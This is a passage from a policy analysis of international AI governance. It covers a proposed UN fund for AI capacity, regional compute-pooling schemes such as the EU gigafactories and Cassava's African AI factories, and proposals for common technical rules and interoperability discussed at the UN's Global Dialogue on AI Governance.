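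The fund therefore meets the demand for minimum capacity much better than it addresses the complaint about concentration. A government that can test and adapt foreign AI is in a stronger position as a customer, but it still depends on foreign suppliers.

### Objections to the fund

The report cites an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006, but that is only about $130 million a year. At that rate, an AI fund would need almost eight years to collect $1 billion, and any chips bought at the start would be far out of date by then. Voluntary funding is also unreliable, because technology companies could stop donating whenever they liked, whereas airline passengers pay the charge with their tickets.

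Bonds would make the money more dependable, because donors to Gavi's scheme sign legally binding pledges. But governments would first have to agree to sign, and many are short of money. The United Nations report acknowledges growing fiscal pressure but argues that cutting spending on AI now would be short-sighted. It presents the fund as an investment, since regions that gain AI infrastructure and tools become new markets. That may persuade countries whose companies sell AI, but it gives potential donors with little to sell less reason to contribute.

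Donors may also be tired of new funds. In 2025 an African summit resolved to set up a $60 billion AI fund, at least 20 times the size of the proposed UN fund. The Secretary-General's report warns that several recent announcements did not make clear where the money would come from, and his own proposal is open to the same criticism. In defence of the proposal, the report says that regional funds leave gaps. Even if the African fund covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing.

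Some of the aid would go back to foreign suppliers. The report expects the poorest countries to begin with a little compute of their own and rent the rest from the cloud. If a ministry receives $1 million and spends it on an American or Chinese cloud service, nearly all the money leaves the country, and the supplier gains a customer whose staff have learned its products. Free computing credits have the same effect once they run out and the ministry has to pay.

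Under the report's safeguards, countries would receive services only at their own request and in line with their national strategies, and the advisory group is meant to prevent commercial interests from dominating. But donors would sit on the steering committee, and the report does not say whether a technology company that gave money would count as a donor. A stricter fund could bar suppliers from the committee and require systems that ministries can move to another provider. Money for salaries, local data and testing is much more likely to stay in the country than money for chips.

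Algeria's minister told the United Nations session that he had seen capacity-building projects train a small group, produce a report and fade away. A temporary fund can also leave a government with lasting costs, because a cluster needs electricity, repairs and staff every year. A government that could not afford a cluster before the grant may not be able to afford its upkeep afterwards. The report's answer is that countries in tier 1 find it easier to attract development finance. That is plausible for some of them, but loans have to be repaid, and uses such as improving hospital records may not bring in the revenue to do so.

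As another way to make the results last, Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab suggested that funders support local research organisations, civic technology groups and professional bodies, because these survive changes of government. Such groups also cost far less than data centres, so a small fund could support many of them.

### What donors had pledged by December 2026

The fund was still a proposal during the Dialogue, a year after the Secretary-General published his report. He had submitted the report to the General Assembly for consideration in the session that ended in September 2025. In July 2026 Pakistan's minister was still asking governments to "effectively advance the consideration" of the proposal. The UN's progress tracker (*Objective 5.9*) marks a milestone on AI financing as completed, but that milestone was the submission of the report.

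The latest opportunity to pledge money to the global fund was an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026. Its closing declaration urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) mentions no contribution to the fund. A donor may have pledged money with less publicity, but there is no sign of anything close to $1 billion.

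Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the fund. Participants in Bridgetown also made a narrower proposal, which could go ahead without the fund. They wanted governments, businesses and philanthropists to give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of chips.

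## Countries pooling their computing power

Participants in Bridgetown proposed a regional pool of chips. This is one form of what Chatham House calls a compute coalition, a group of countries that share computing resources, infrastructure and expertise to depend less on the United States and China. The think tank cites as examples the European Union's AI Continent Action Plan, Brazil's national AI plan and an "AI factory" initiative in Africa.

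The word "pool" covers several arrangements. Governments can buy a machine together and share time on it. A country or university can lend others time on a machine it already has. A private company can also build data centres in several countries and sell computing time to anyone who pays. Joint owners make the rules for their machine, borrowers depend on the lender's goodwill, and customers have to accept the company's prices.

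Sharing saves the most money when each member needs compute only some of the time. Suppose five countries each need 1,000 chips for ten weeks a year to train models. They could buy 1,000 chips together and take turns, instead of buying 5,000 separately and leaving them idle for four-fifths of the year. At the cost of xAI's Colossus cluster, about $35,000 per chip, they would pay $35 million instead of $175 million. They would save much less on a service that runs all year, such as summarising clinic notes, because every country would need the chips at once.

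### Europe's AI factories and gigafactories

The EU has the largest scheme, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries pool money for supercomputers. Its announcement, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), reports that 12 supercomputers are already deployed. There are also 19 AI factories, which give start-ups and small companies free support, and 13 associated "antennas". The most powerful AI factory is JUPITER, in Germany, with a capacity of about 24,000 H100 chips.

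The next step is up to seven "gigafactories", in which the EU and national governments will be customers rather than owners. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets their minimum sizes. Four medium sites must open with the equivalent of 25,000 H100 chips each and grow to 75,000. Three large ones must open with 40,000 each and grow to 100,000. If all seven go ahead, together they will have the equivalent of at least 220,000 H100s at opening and 600,000 at full size.

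EuroHPC JU expects each site to cost at least €4–5 billion, which private consortia have to raise. In return, the EU and participating states promise to buy computing time at an agreed price. The EU's payments may not exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the states must at least match them. A site with €4 billion of equipment could therefore get up to €680 million from the EU. If the states only matched that amount, the consortium would have to earn back the remaining two-thirds of the equipment's cost from other customers.

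Most of the public money is not yet certain. The EU has committed €1 billion, and another €4 billion depends on its budget after 2027, according to Open Future's critical analysis *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). Eighteen of the 27 member states have signed the agreement to buy computing time together, but the Netherlands, where ASML is based, has not, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity*.

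Bidding for the large sites closed on 3 December 2026. The deadline for the medium ones is now 4 February 2027, because some governments needed more time to approve their contributions, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The winners will have up to 18 months after signing their contracts to start operating, so much of the first phase may not be running until the second half of 2028. If the world's computing capacity keeps doubling every seven months, it will be about eight times its current level by then.

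A company under EU control must lead each consortium that runs a site. Operational data must stay in the EU, and qualified staff must do the critical technical work there. If an agreement to give foreign organisations access raises security concerns, a public body must approve it.

The rules are looser on hardware and on large customers. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure chips for the sites. EuroHPC JU only encourages bidders to use European chips in the second phase, though it expects a European-controlled software system within four years of opening.

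American cloud companies may also sign up as anchor customers, which commit to buying a lot of capacity. EuroHPC JU may exempt the services they run there from its general sovereignty conditions, although it still requires screening of the services' users. In March the German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) asked EuroHPC JU to reject any consortium dominated by non-European cloud providers. The requirement for an EU-controlled leader partly meets this request, but it doesn't limit how much capacity those providers may rent.

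Open Future argues that the customers large enough to make the gigafactories profitable will probably include the companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. If an American cloud company rented half a site, it would decide how to use that half.

### Brazil's research partnerships

Brazil's plan supports 100 joint AI research projects with Latin American and African partners, according to Chatham House. The government presented the plan in July 2024, with a budget of 23 billion reais up to 2028 and a supercomputer intended to be among the five most powerful in the world. Public rankings leave out many company-owned clusters, so a place in the top five would mean less than it seems to.

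The partners share research more than machines. A university in Mozambique might gain Brazilian colleagues, Portuguese-language data and some computing time, but it would own no part of the supercomputer and have no right to use it after the project ended.

Brazil also has little compute to share. Fabro Steibel of the Rio research institute ITS told the 2025 Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting on internet policy, that Brazil has 1% of the world's data centres and 0.2% of its computing power (Digital Watch, *Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI*, 2025). Brazil borrows some capacity itself, through a supercomputer partnership with Spain that Steibel mentioned in the same session (Internet Governance Forum, *Bridging the Compute Divide A Global Alliance for AI*, 2025).

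### Cassava's AI factories in Africa

The African initiative is a private business run by Cassava Technologies, which was founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa. The company rents out time on Nvidia chips to companies, governments and researchers. The service began in South Africa, and the company plans to expand it to Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and Morocco, according to its *Cassava scales African AI Infrastructure with NVIDIA-Powered AI Factories*. Governments don't have to contribute money or machines. The countries share only a supplier, which can spread its costs across customers in several countries.

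Progress has been slower than planned. The first cluster was due in South Africa by June 2025 (NTU, *Nvidia and Zimbabwean billionaire to boost African AI capacity*, 2025), but Cassava announced its launch only in March 2026. The full plan is for 12,000 chips in five countries at a cost of $720 million (*Masiyiwa’s Cassava taps Silicon Valley’s Graphiant to secure African networks*, 2026). In November, a Cassava executive said the Cape Town site had 2,000 chips and that this was not enough (Tredger, *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions*, 2026). A second site opened in Egypt in September, with Vodafone as a partner (Whitehead, *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory*, 2026).

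Demand in Cape Town appears strong. The site is already running at full capacity, and Cassava is seeking up to $1 billion from American and Middle Eastern investors, mostly to buy more Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised by Popa (2026) in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI*. The talks may still fail.

Cassava's clearest advantage over a foreign cloud company may be that customers can pay in local currency, a feature Chatham House highlights. Suppose a start-up in Lagos pays an American company $1,000 a month for computing time. If the naira loses half its value against the dollar, the start-up's bill in naira doubles. A price set in naira would stay the same until Cassava raised it. Cassava presumably buys its chips in dollars, so it would probably have to raise its prices eventually, but the start-up would have some time to adjust.

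Prices in local currency also help customers who cannot easily get dollars. Foreign exchange restrictions limit access to cloud services in countries such as Ethiopia, according to *Bridging the new digital divide*, published by the mobile industry trade body GSMA.

Electricity constrains growth. The Cassava executive estimated that Africa would need more than 100 megawatts for 40,000 chips. At that rate, the 12,000 planned chips would need about 30 megawatts. Awonusi (2026), in *The grid inside the grid*, warns that the electricity deals behind AI factories could create private islands of reliable power inside weak public systems. A hospital next to a working AI factory could then still have regular power cuts.

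### Borrowed supercomputers, a "CERN for AI" and Oman's hubs

Katharina Frey runs the International Computation and AI Network, which arranges loans of computing time. It helped African weather researchers get time on Swiss supercomputers. Its members are academic institutions in Africa and Europe and one university in Singapore, and the Swiss government and Finland's foreign ministry support it. Frey told the United Nations session on AI divides that researchers can often work together where governments find it difficult. She was still looking for members in Latin America and the Middle East.

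Countries can start lending computing time quickly because the machines already exist, but the lender decides how much to lend and for how long. This matters little for a research project, which can wait a month for its turn, but it is a problem for services needed every day, such as weather forecasts for farmers.

At the same session, Brazil's technology ambassador, Eugenio Vargas Garcia, recalled earlier talk of a "CERN for AI" and said the idea deserved more exploration. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, belongs to its member states, which fund it together and share the results. A version for AI would be fully owned by the countries that took part. The ambassador did not propose a budget or a site, and no other speaker in the session took up the idea.

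The comparison with CERN is imperfect because a particle accelerator remains useful for decades and no company is building a bigger one to sell access. Members of an AI version would have to keep buying new chips to match companies that earn money from their own.

Oman offers to host machines for others. Its representative told the session about the country's many submarine cables and a "digital triangle" of connected hubs with several gigawatts of capacity. One gigawatt would power more than three clusters the size of Colossus. Oman also advertises its neutrality, which may reassure customers who worry about pressure from a host government but gives less protection from a regional war. Popa notes that data centres in the Gulf became targets during the conflict involving the United States, Israel and Iran.

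### A Gavi for computing power

At the 2025 Internet Governance Forum, Steibel proposed an alliance modelled on Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries. One group would raise and account for the money, a second would decide what to buy, and a third would decide how to share it out. Steibel said Gavi now buys more than a third of the vaccines purchased worldwide each year, and he saw a similar problem in compute, where supply is also limited.

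Alisson O'Beirne, a Canadian government official, supported collective action because it gives countries more negotiating power, according to Digital Watch. She also said market forces would not correct the gap, because suppliers have reason to focus on North America and western Europe. Elena Estavillo Flores, a former Mexican telecoms regulator, found regional infrastructure attractive but doubted that governments could afford it without private investors.

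OpenAI's representative, Ivy Lau-Schindewolf, said that the United States was also short of chips and that "everyone needs more". She presented Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data centre project, as another alliance of technical, financial and political partners. Stargate's budget is 50,000 times the $10 million that O'Beirne announced for an "equal compute network", which Canada is developing with the United Kingdom.

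A buyers' alliance gets better terms when losing its orders would hurt sellers. To match Gavi's weight in the vaccine market, an alliance buying AI infrastructure would have to spend about $270 billion a year, roughly a third of the $800 billion the world now spends. Even the larger version of the proposed Global Fund for AI, at $3 billion in total, would be a minor customer. Memory chips are sold out through 2027, so suppliers have little need to give it a discount.

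Still, a small alliance could save its members money on contracts and technical advice, and let a country that needs only 50 chips join a larger order. Steibel stressed that countries need access to compute, not necessarily machines of their own, so the alliance could also buy time on existing clusters.

### Whether pooling reduces dependence

Pooling can make a country less dependent on foreign cloud companies, but none of these schemes frees it from foreign chipmakers. The schemes are also small beside the largest commercial clusters, such as Colossus, which had 200,000 chips in March 2025. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had been doubling every nine months. If that continued, the largest cluster of December 2026 would match the performance of about a million H100 chips.

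The table uses that estimate. It counts each of Cassava's chips as one H100, which understates its capacity if the chips are newer.

| Scheme | Who makes the chips | Who runs the machines | Who decides on access | Size compared with the largest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | Mainly American companies | Private consortia under EU-controlled leaders | The operators, with public approval for sensitive foreign users | All seven: 22% at opening, 60% at full size |
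| Brazil's plan | Almost certainly foreign companies | Brazilian research institutions | Brazilian institutions | No direct comparison; Brazil has 0.2% of world compute |
| Cassava | Nvidia | Cassava and local partners | Cassava | 0.2% in Cape Town, 1.2% if it installs all 12,000 chips |
| International Computation and AI Network | Foreign companies, including Nvidia | Existing computing centres | The lending centres | A small share of research machines |

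Only the EU's scheme would come near the computing power of the largest cluster, and only if all seven sites reach full size, by which time companies will have built bigger clusters. A single large gigafactory with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have a tenth of the estimated computing power of today's largest cluster. This would be enough to train capable models, but probably not the leading ones.

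Dependence on American chips matters most if the United States tightens its export controls, because it could then refuse to sell Europe replacements for JUPITER's chips. Cassava is more exposed because most of its planned chips have not yet been delivered. Pooling might help the EU negotiate, since the Commission obtained its letters of intent from the three American chipmakers as one large buyer, but those letters do not bind the US government.

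Control over the machines would still have mattered in June 2026, when the United States cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models. A health ministry running an open-weight model on Cassava's chips would have been unaffected, but one using Cassava's machines to reach a proprietary American model could have lost its service despite the local data centre. Cassava offers both arrangements. It sells access to leading foreign models and, since October, has also hosted Nvidia's Nemotron models locally, according to Cassava Technologies' *Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption*.

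Pooling also makes members dependent on one another. If Kenya hosted a cluster for its neighbours, a power shortage or a change of government in Nairobi could interrupt public services in Uganda. A treaty could guarantee every member a share of the computing time, and members could keep copies of their data and models at home, but they would still need somewhere else to run the models if the cluster went down.

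### The case for small amounts of compute

Defenders of these schemes reply that most countries do not need to match a commercial cluster. Awonusi, despite objecting to the electricity deals, argues that African researchers and firms cannot take a meaningful part in AI if they have to rent all their computing power abroad. On this view, it is useful to compare a scheme's capacity with the work a country wants to do, much of which needs little computing power.

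If adapting a small open-weight model to a local language takes 64 chips for a week, Cape Town's 2,000 chips could complete about 1,600 such projects a year if they did nothing else. If training a frontier model takes 200,000 chips for 100 days, the same cluster would need more than 27 years to train one. On these assumptions, the cluster is ample for adapting small models but almost useless for training frontier models.

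Language technology suits small clusters because larger ones do not solve its main problems. A speaker from the UN's forum on indigenous issues told the UN session that about 6,000 of the world's 7,000 languages lack the foundations for AI. The speaker added that developers cannot simply build systems for large groups and scale them down, because small communities have different data and use technology differently. A member of the Scientific Panel who works at Microsoft's AI lab in Nairobi likewise advised against relying on one model to understand every language and context. Namibia asked for "lean models". Cassava plans to start with Swahili and then add languages such as Zulu and Afrikaans.

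Research and charity work also need relatively little compute. The Rockefeller Foundation (2025) arranged for Cassava to give computing time to several organisations that the foundation funds across eight African countries. Such groups may need a cluster for a few weeks at a time, and sharing saves the most when use is that brief.

The argument is weaker for national public services, which need compute all day and will need more as their staff use AI more. The 2,000-chip cluster in Cape Town was full within months of opening. When a shared cluster is full, someone has to decide whether the weather forecast, the hospital or the start-up goes first, and Cassava makes that decision on its own machines.

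## Common technical rules and the limits of what the UN can do

Governments give up far less by agreeing on rules for AI than by sharing chips. If two countries describe risks in the same way and trust each other's tests, a developer that passes in one can enter the other's market without repeating the tests. On 7 August 2026, a month after the Geneva meeting, Chatham House published a short comment arguing that the UN would be most effective at this kind of work.

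### Chatham House's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The UN cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China, or compete with the groupings they lead, Pax Silica and WAICO.
2. Other countries can still strengthen their position by linking the AI initiatives they already have and agreeing on basic technical standards.
3. Small coalitions can do this without deadlock, because they don't need every government's consent.
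4. The UN should therefore connect these coalitions, through an approach that Chatham House calls a "Dialogue of Dialogues".

The first premise is sound. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria's state secretary told the closing plenary that voluntary guidelines were not enough and asked for a binding global framework, and Bahrain's minister said his country was exploring a study of a global AI treaty. But a treaty binds only the countries that join it, and the United States had just told the same plenary that voluntary cooperation was the only workable approach to AI security. The UN's budget is also small compared with spending on AI. Its regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, according to The Hitavada's *'UN risks going broke by Aug end'* (2026), and the world spends that much on AI infrastructure in about 38 hours.

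Some evidence supports the third premise. Rwanda's minister told the plenary that 49 African countries had adopted a joint declaration on AI in Kigali in 2025. Singapore's minister said the 11 members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, had agreed to develop common rules for moving data across borders. But it is much easier for governments to sign a declaration than to agree on a test whose results all their regulators will accept.

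Another organisation could do the connecting instead of the UN. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, has widely used principles for AI, and ISO publishes international technical standards. The main reason to prefer the UN is that it is the only place where all 193 member states can take part, as Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, told the plenary. This matters most to the 118 countries that have no part in the other major discussions.

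Chatham House likens its plan to the UN's climate science panel, its civil aviation agency and the World Health Organization. The comparison with aviation is generous, because the Dialogue has no treaty behind it. Governments signed a treaty that gives the aviation agency the power to set standards, and an airline may lose access to foreign airports if its home country does not meet them.

### What speakers proposed at the "Dialogue of Dialogues"

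Chatham House writes that the Geneva meeting "resulted in a proposal" for a Dialogue of Dialogues. In the programme, the phrase is the title of a 90-minute session on the second afternoon, and no speaker in that session proposed a mechanism of that name.

The aim behind the phrase comes from the organisers. Before the meeting, Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* described the Dialogue as a forum for connecting existing initiatives. Ambassador López said in closing that its task was "not to replace these valuable efforts, but to connect them". According to UN ODET, the Co-Chairs' Summary also calls for more coherence among existing initiatives. The plan to do this through UN-coordinated coalitions is Chatham House's own.

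Speakers in the session made several other proposals, which the United Nations transcript sets out:

- Emma Theofelus, Namibia's technology minister, wanted a shared but flexible reference framework by May 2027, which small states could use as a template for their own laws.
- Gaia Marcus, who directs the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, wanted minimum standards for all countries and a permanent way for affected communities to influence them.
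- Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wanted international pressure on developers to proceed at a safe pace.
- Rebecca Finlay, head of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, passed on a suggestion to match the Scientific Panel's seven working groups to the Dialogue's four themes.

Theofelus's framework and Marcus's minimum standards come closest to Chatham House's technical baselines. Tallinn's proposal conflicts with Chatham House's first premise, because the leading developers are American and Chinese and the UN cannot slow them down without their governments' cooperation.

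The Partnerships Hub, a section of the Dialogue's website that opened in May 2026, lists more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Contributors can report progress on their entries through 2027, according to UN Cambodia. Chatham House expects the Hub to foster consensus and collaboration. A ministry could find a partner there, but nobody negotiates a common standard on the Hub. The UN AI Resource Hub, which three agencies presented on the same afternoon, is a separate catalogue of the UN's own AI projects.

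### How common rules save a small developer money

Interoperability in AI governance means one country's regulators can understand and accept another country's rules, tests and documents. In *Thematic discussion 3*, the United Nations' transcript of the Geneva session on safe AI, an official from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, compared it to travelling with a laptop and an adapter. Countries keep their own sockets and voltages, and the adapter lets the same laptop work in all of them.

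Rwanda's minister said that African entrepreneurs struggle to expand "when every market has a different rulebook". Suppose a six-person company in Kigali has built software that checks chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, and wants to sell it in five countries. Each country requires documents that cost $15,000 to prepare, a $40,000 test and a $5,000 application.

If the five sets of rules have nothing in common, the company pays for everything five times. One country may put all medical software in its highest risk class, while another classifies it by how far doctors rely on the result, so even the product description has to change. With shared risk classes and a standard set of documents, the company can write the documents once. If regulators also accept each other's test reports, it can test once and add a cheaper $6,000 check on local patients in each of the other four countries.

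| Cost to the company | Five separate sets of rules | Shared risk classes and documents | Shared test reports as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | $75,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Main test | $200,000 | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Local checks | – | – | $24,000 |
| Applications | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Total | $300,000 | $240,000 | $104,000 |

In this example, shared classes and documents save a fifth of the cost, and accepting test reports brings the saving to about two-thirds. The effect on small countries may be larger. Entering a sixth country costs the company $60,000 under separate rules but $11,000 under the fullest arrangement. If it expects to earn $30,000 there, it will enter only under the fullest arrangement, and patients there will otherwise go without the software.

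Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the session that fragmented rules burden small firms and developers from low-income countries the most. He said they also let companies move to wherever oversight is weakest and make it hard to tell whose law applies when a system built in one country causes harm in another.

One country in the example can still ban a product that another permits, as long as both know the product's risk class and what the test measured.

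Finding out what a test measured can be difficult. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology services company, told the session that the company had tried to use an AI model to match requirements from different rulebooks and found the task much harder than expected. One obstacle was that the rulebooks define "transparency" differently. He said that in the ISO standard it means the developer can explain how the model reaches its results, while under the European Union's AI Act it means keeping system logs and other evidence. A company could therefore pass one check and fail the other. Ahmed concluded that a shared vocabulary was not enough and that experts needed to match the individual requirements under each heading.

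Japan has had more success. Its adviser Yoichi Iida said Japan was comparing the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies, with ASEAN's framework for advanced models. He said the two had far more in common than not, and that differences in society or culture explained many of the gaps. But a mismatch between voluntary codes has few consequences, whereas a regulator who accepts the wrong test report under a binding law may let a dangerous product into hospitals. Even the G7 has not promoted the Hiroshima code consistently. According to Tanner and colleagues, the texts that G7 leaders adopted in June 2026 did not mention it.

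### Costa Rica's proposal for 2027

Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, co-chaired the session on safe AI. She said the world needed a common way to prove that countries and companies were applying AI principles, not more principles. Her proposal was "minimal viable interoperability", a phrase adapted from the software industry, where a minimum viable product is the simplest version that works. It has five parts, which she wanted countries to advance before the second Dialogue in May 2027:

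- **Shared terminology**, so that a word such as "transparency" means the same thing in different rulebooks.
- **Comparable risk classifications**, so that a regulator can tell how another country has ranked a product.
- **Consistent documentation**, so that a developer can reuse most of its paperwork.
- **Interoperable incident reporting**, so that a hospital in one country can learn from a failure in another.
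- **Multilingual evaluation methods**, so that a test in English does not stand in for performance in Swahili or Quechua.

The five parts would take the Kigali company only as far as the middle column of the table. Most of the saving comes from accepting foreign test reports, which Bogantes Zamora treated as a later goal that countries should start building towards. Her order makes sense, because a regulator has little reason to accept a report without knowing what its terms mean. But small developers may therefore see only modest savings in 2027, even if governments agree on all five parts.

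Incident reports could be useful sooner. If a clinic in Peru finds that an X-ray program misses tuberculosis in children, a short report in a common format could warn every other clinic that uses the program. No government would have to change its law on which products to approve.

Several governments made related proposals in the plenary. Zimbabwe asked for mutual recognition of AI ethics standards and a pledge of "interoperability by default". Chile proposed a network of regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products, under common rules. The Netherlands wanted frameworks that work together without a single global rulebook. Indonesia also preferred interoperability to uniformity but summed up its position as "capacity before compliance". A country without trained testers cannot do much with a shared test method. Malawi's minister complained that countries like his lacked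 scale but had to meet the same high standards.

There is little sign that the work has started. The UN's list of initiatives from the Geneva meeting omits Costa Rica's proposal. The two ambassadors who will chair the New York session took up their roles on 16 October 2026, less than seven months before it. New York University's Center on International Cooperation had expected a slower pace, and in January it proposed a "Regulatory Interoperability Mechanism" as one of six results that the first two Dialogues together should produce (NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026)).

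### Coalitions on watermarks and deepfakes

Chatham House suggests starting with what it calls regulatory coalitions, in which governments, researchers, civil society and AI laboratories work out a common standard for one problem. Its examples are watermarking, detecting deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) and safeguarding against AI-generated material showing sexual exploitation.

A watermark is a pattern hidden in the pictures or sound an AI system produces. A detector built for that pattern can find it. If ten companies each use their own pattern, a newspaper in Dakar that wants to check a video of a politician needs ten detectors, and some companies may not share theirs. If all ten follow one standard, the newspaper needs one detector and very little computing power.

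A coalition cannot bind those who stay outside it. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home may be able to remove the watermark, so the newspaper could not assume that an unmarked video is genuine. The standard would help most with fakes made on popular commercial services, but only if the companies that run those services, many of them American or Chinese, choose to join.

Child protection is probably the easiest subject to start with, because governments already agree on the aim. G7 leaders called in June for coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to Tanner and colleagues. The Secretary-General announced an AI Child Safety Pledge in Geneva, and the Co-Chairs' Summary singles out children for protection.

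Chatham House points to the EU's AI Act as a model for such standards. But the Act is a binding law backed by courts, so it offers little evidence of how well a voluntary coalition would hold together. The EU has also had trouble keeping to its own timetable, and in 2026 it postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

### Whether common rules narrow the compute gap

Common rules do not give any country more chips. If every government adopted Costa Rica's five parts, the United States would still have 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022. The money companies save under common rules would not buy much compute either. The company in Kigali saves $196,000 under the fullest arrangement, enough to rent about seven chips for a year at $3 an hour each.

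Common technical rules could weaken the influence that countries and companies with the most computing power have over which risks researchers measure, which languages they test and whose certificates count. Bogantes Zamora told the United Nations session that "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence". If a common method requires tests in several languages and accepts results from a laboratory in San José or Nairobi, developers elsewhere have to take those results into account. The laboratory needs far less compute to run the tests than it would to train the model.

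Common rules also make it easier for users of foreign AI to change suppliers. A health ministry that loses access to an American model, as foreign users did in June 2026, has to check a replacement before using it on patients' notes. If the replacement comes with a test report in a familiar format, the ministry can skip some of those checks and switch sooner, though it still depends on a foreign supplier.

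The same savings are available to the largest companies. An American developer that needs one set of documents instead of five can enter small markets more cheaply, and may take customers from local firms. Brad Smith of Microsoft was among those who asked the plenary for interoperable rules, saying that companies and governments could not navigate a patchwork. Small firms gain more in proportion to their size, because $300,000 could be a year's budget for the company in Kigali but is trivial for Microsoft. But a small firm that enters five countries cheaply still has to compete there with companies that own far more chips.

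Shared technical formats can do a little more than shared rules. The head of Current AI, a public-private partnership, described a chatbot made entirely from open components, with a model from Switzerland, computing power from Finland and data from India. No country had to supply everything, but the chatbot still depended on computing power that Finland could stop supplying.

### Fragmentation, corporate influence and a lack of authority

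Chatham House acknowledges that its plan could make fragmentation worse. If a European coalition agrees on one watermark and an Asian coalition on another, developers have two standards to follow where there were none before. The Scientific Panel already counts more than 40 types of AI governance instrument.

Matching ten national frameworks with one another takes 45 separate comparisons, each like the one between Japan and ASEAN, while matching all ten with a single reference text takes only ten. This reduction is the strongest practical argument for a central coordinator, but the reference text has to stay the same long enough for people to use it. Tallinn told the plenary that AI was changing every quarter and would soon change every month, too fast for a yearly process to keep up. Common definitions and reporting formats should go out of date more slowly than tests of particular abilities.

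Corporate influence is a risk because companies know most about their own systems. Regulators need that knowledge to write a useful test, but whoever helps write it can make it easy for some products to pass. For example, a method that requires thousands of hours of computing time would favour large developers. Chatham House wants regulators to work with companies and recommends holding the Dialogue alongside the AI for Good summit (run by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency), where industry is well represented. It also asks for independent safeguards under ODET, the UN's technology office.

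Tanner and colleagues report that since July the ITU has had a commission of about 44 members, including the heads of Nvidia and Amazon alongside presidents and UN officials. The commission is separate from the Dialogue, but the ITU helps to run both. Marcus's proposal to give affected communities a permanent role would provide some counterweight to the companies if those communities could see draft tests and object to them. The 2027 session in New York will take place alongside a UN science forum instead of the ITU summit, which may reduce the companies' presence.

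Aneja and Gupta raise the more basic objection that the UN has no legal authority to turn the discussions into enforceable commitments. They add that researchers had documented many of the harms long before Geneva, and they fault both the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel for seldom identifying which companies and governments are responsible. They think the main task now is for the Dialogue to set out what it expects of governments and frontier developers, including compulsory disclosure and enforceable limits, rather than to open more places for discussion.

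The UN replies that the Dialogue is meant to build shared understanding over several years, not to negotiate, and that a chairs' summary lets every country take part on equal terms. This explains the Dialogue's design but does not answer the complaint, because companies can ignore a shared understanding.

Technical rules can take effect through national law. If five health ministries refuse to buy software without a common test report, a developer has to produce one to sell to them, and the UN needs no power over the developer. Aneja and Gupta suggest that the Dialogue help governments with purchasing standards, disclosure requirements and incident reports. This works better for large buyers than for small ones. A company may decide that a country with half a million people, such as the Maldives, is not worth the effort unless the country buys jointly with others.

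The Dialogue could also gain influence through meetings that leaders already attend. Ryder said the UN could be a reference point for the G7, the G20 and other summits. Closer ties with the separate series of AI summits, which began in Britain in 2023 and is due to continue in Switzerland in 2027, would bring the Dialogue's technical work to more heads of government and company executives. These ties would not give the work legal force, because those summits also produce voluntary declarations. Their hosts also choose whom to invite, so a full merger could deprive the Dialogue of its main advantage, universal membership.

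### The Dialogue's mandate, leadership and money

The United Nations website calls the Dialogue a "recurring annual mechanism", but the current mandate covers only one more meeting. The General Assembly may not decide on the Dialogue's future until it reviews the Global Digital Compact. Mapping one framework onto another takes years, and governments may hesitate to assign staff to that work before they know whether there will be a third meeting.

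Chatham House notes that the new Secretary-General cannot abolish the Dialogue, because the Assembly created it. But the Secretary-General could give it less attention and fewer staff. The ITU, UNESCO, ODET and the Secretary-General's own office support the Dialogue. The ITU and UNESCO, which coordinated the Geneva meeting, have their own leaders and budgets. Chatham House wants ODET to take charge of linking the coalitions, which would make the plan depend more on the next Secretary-General.

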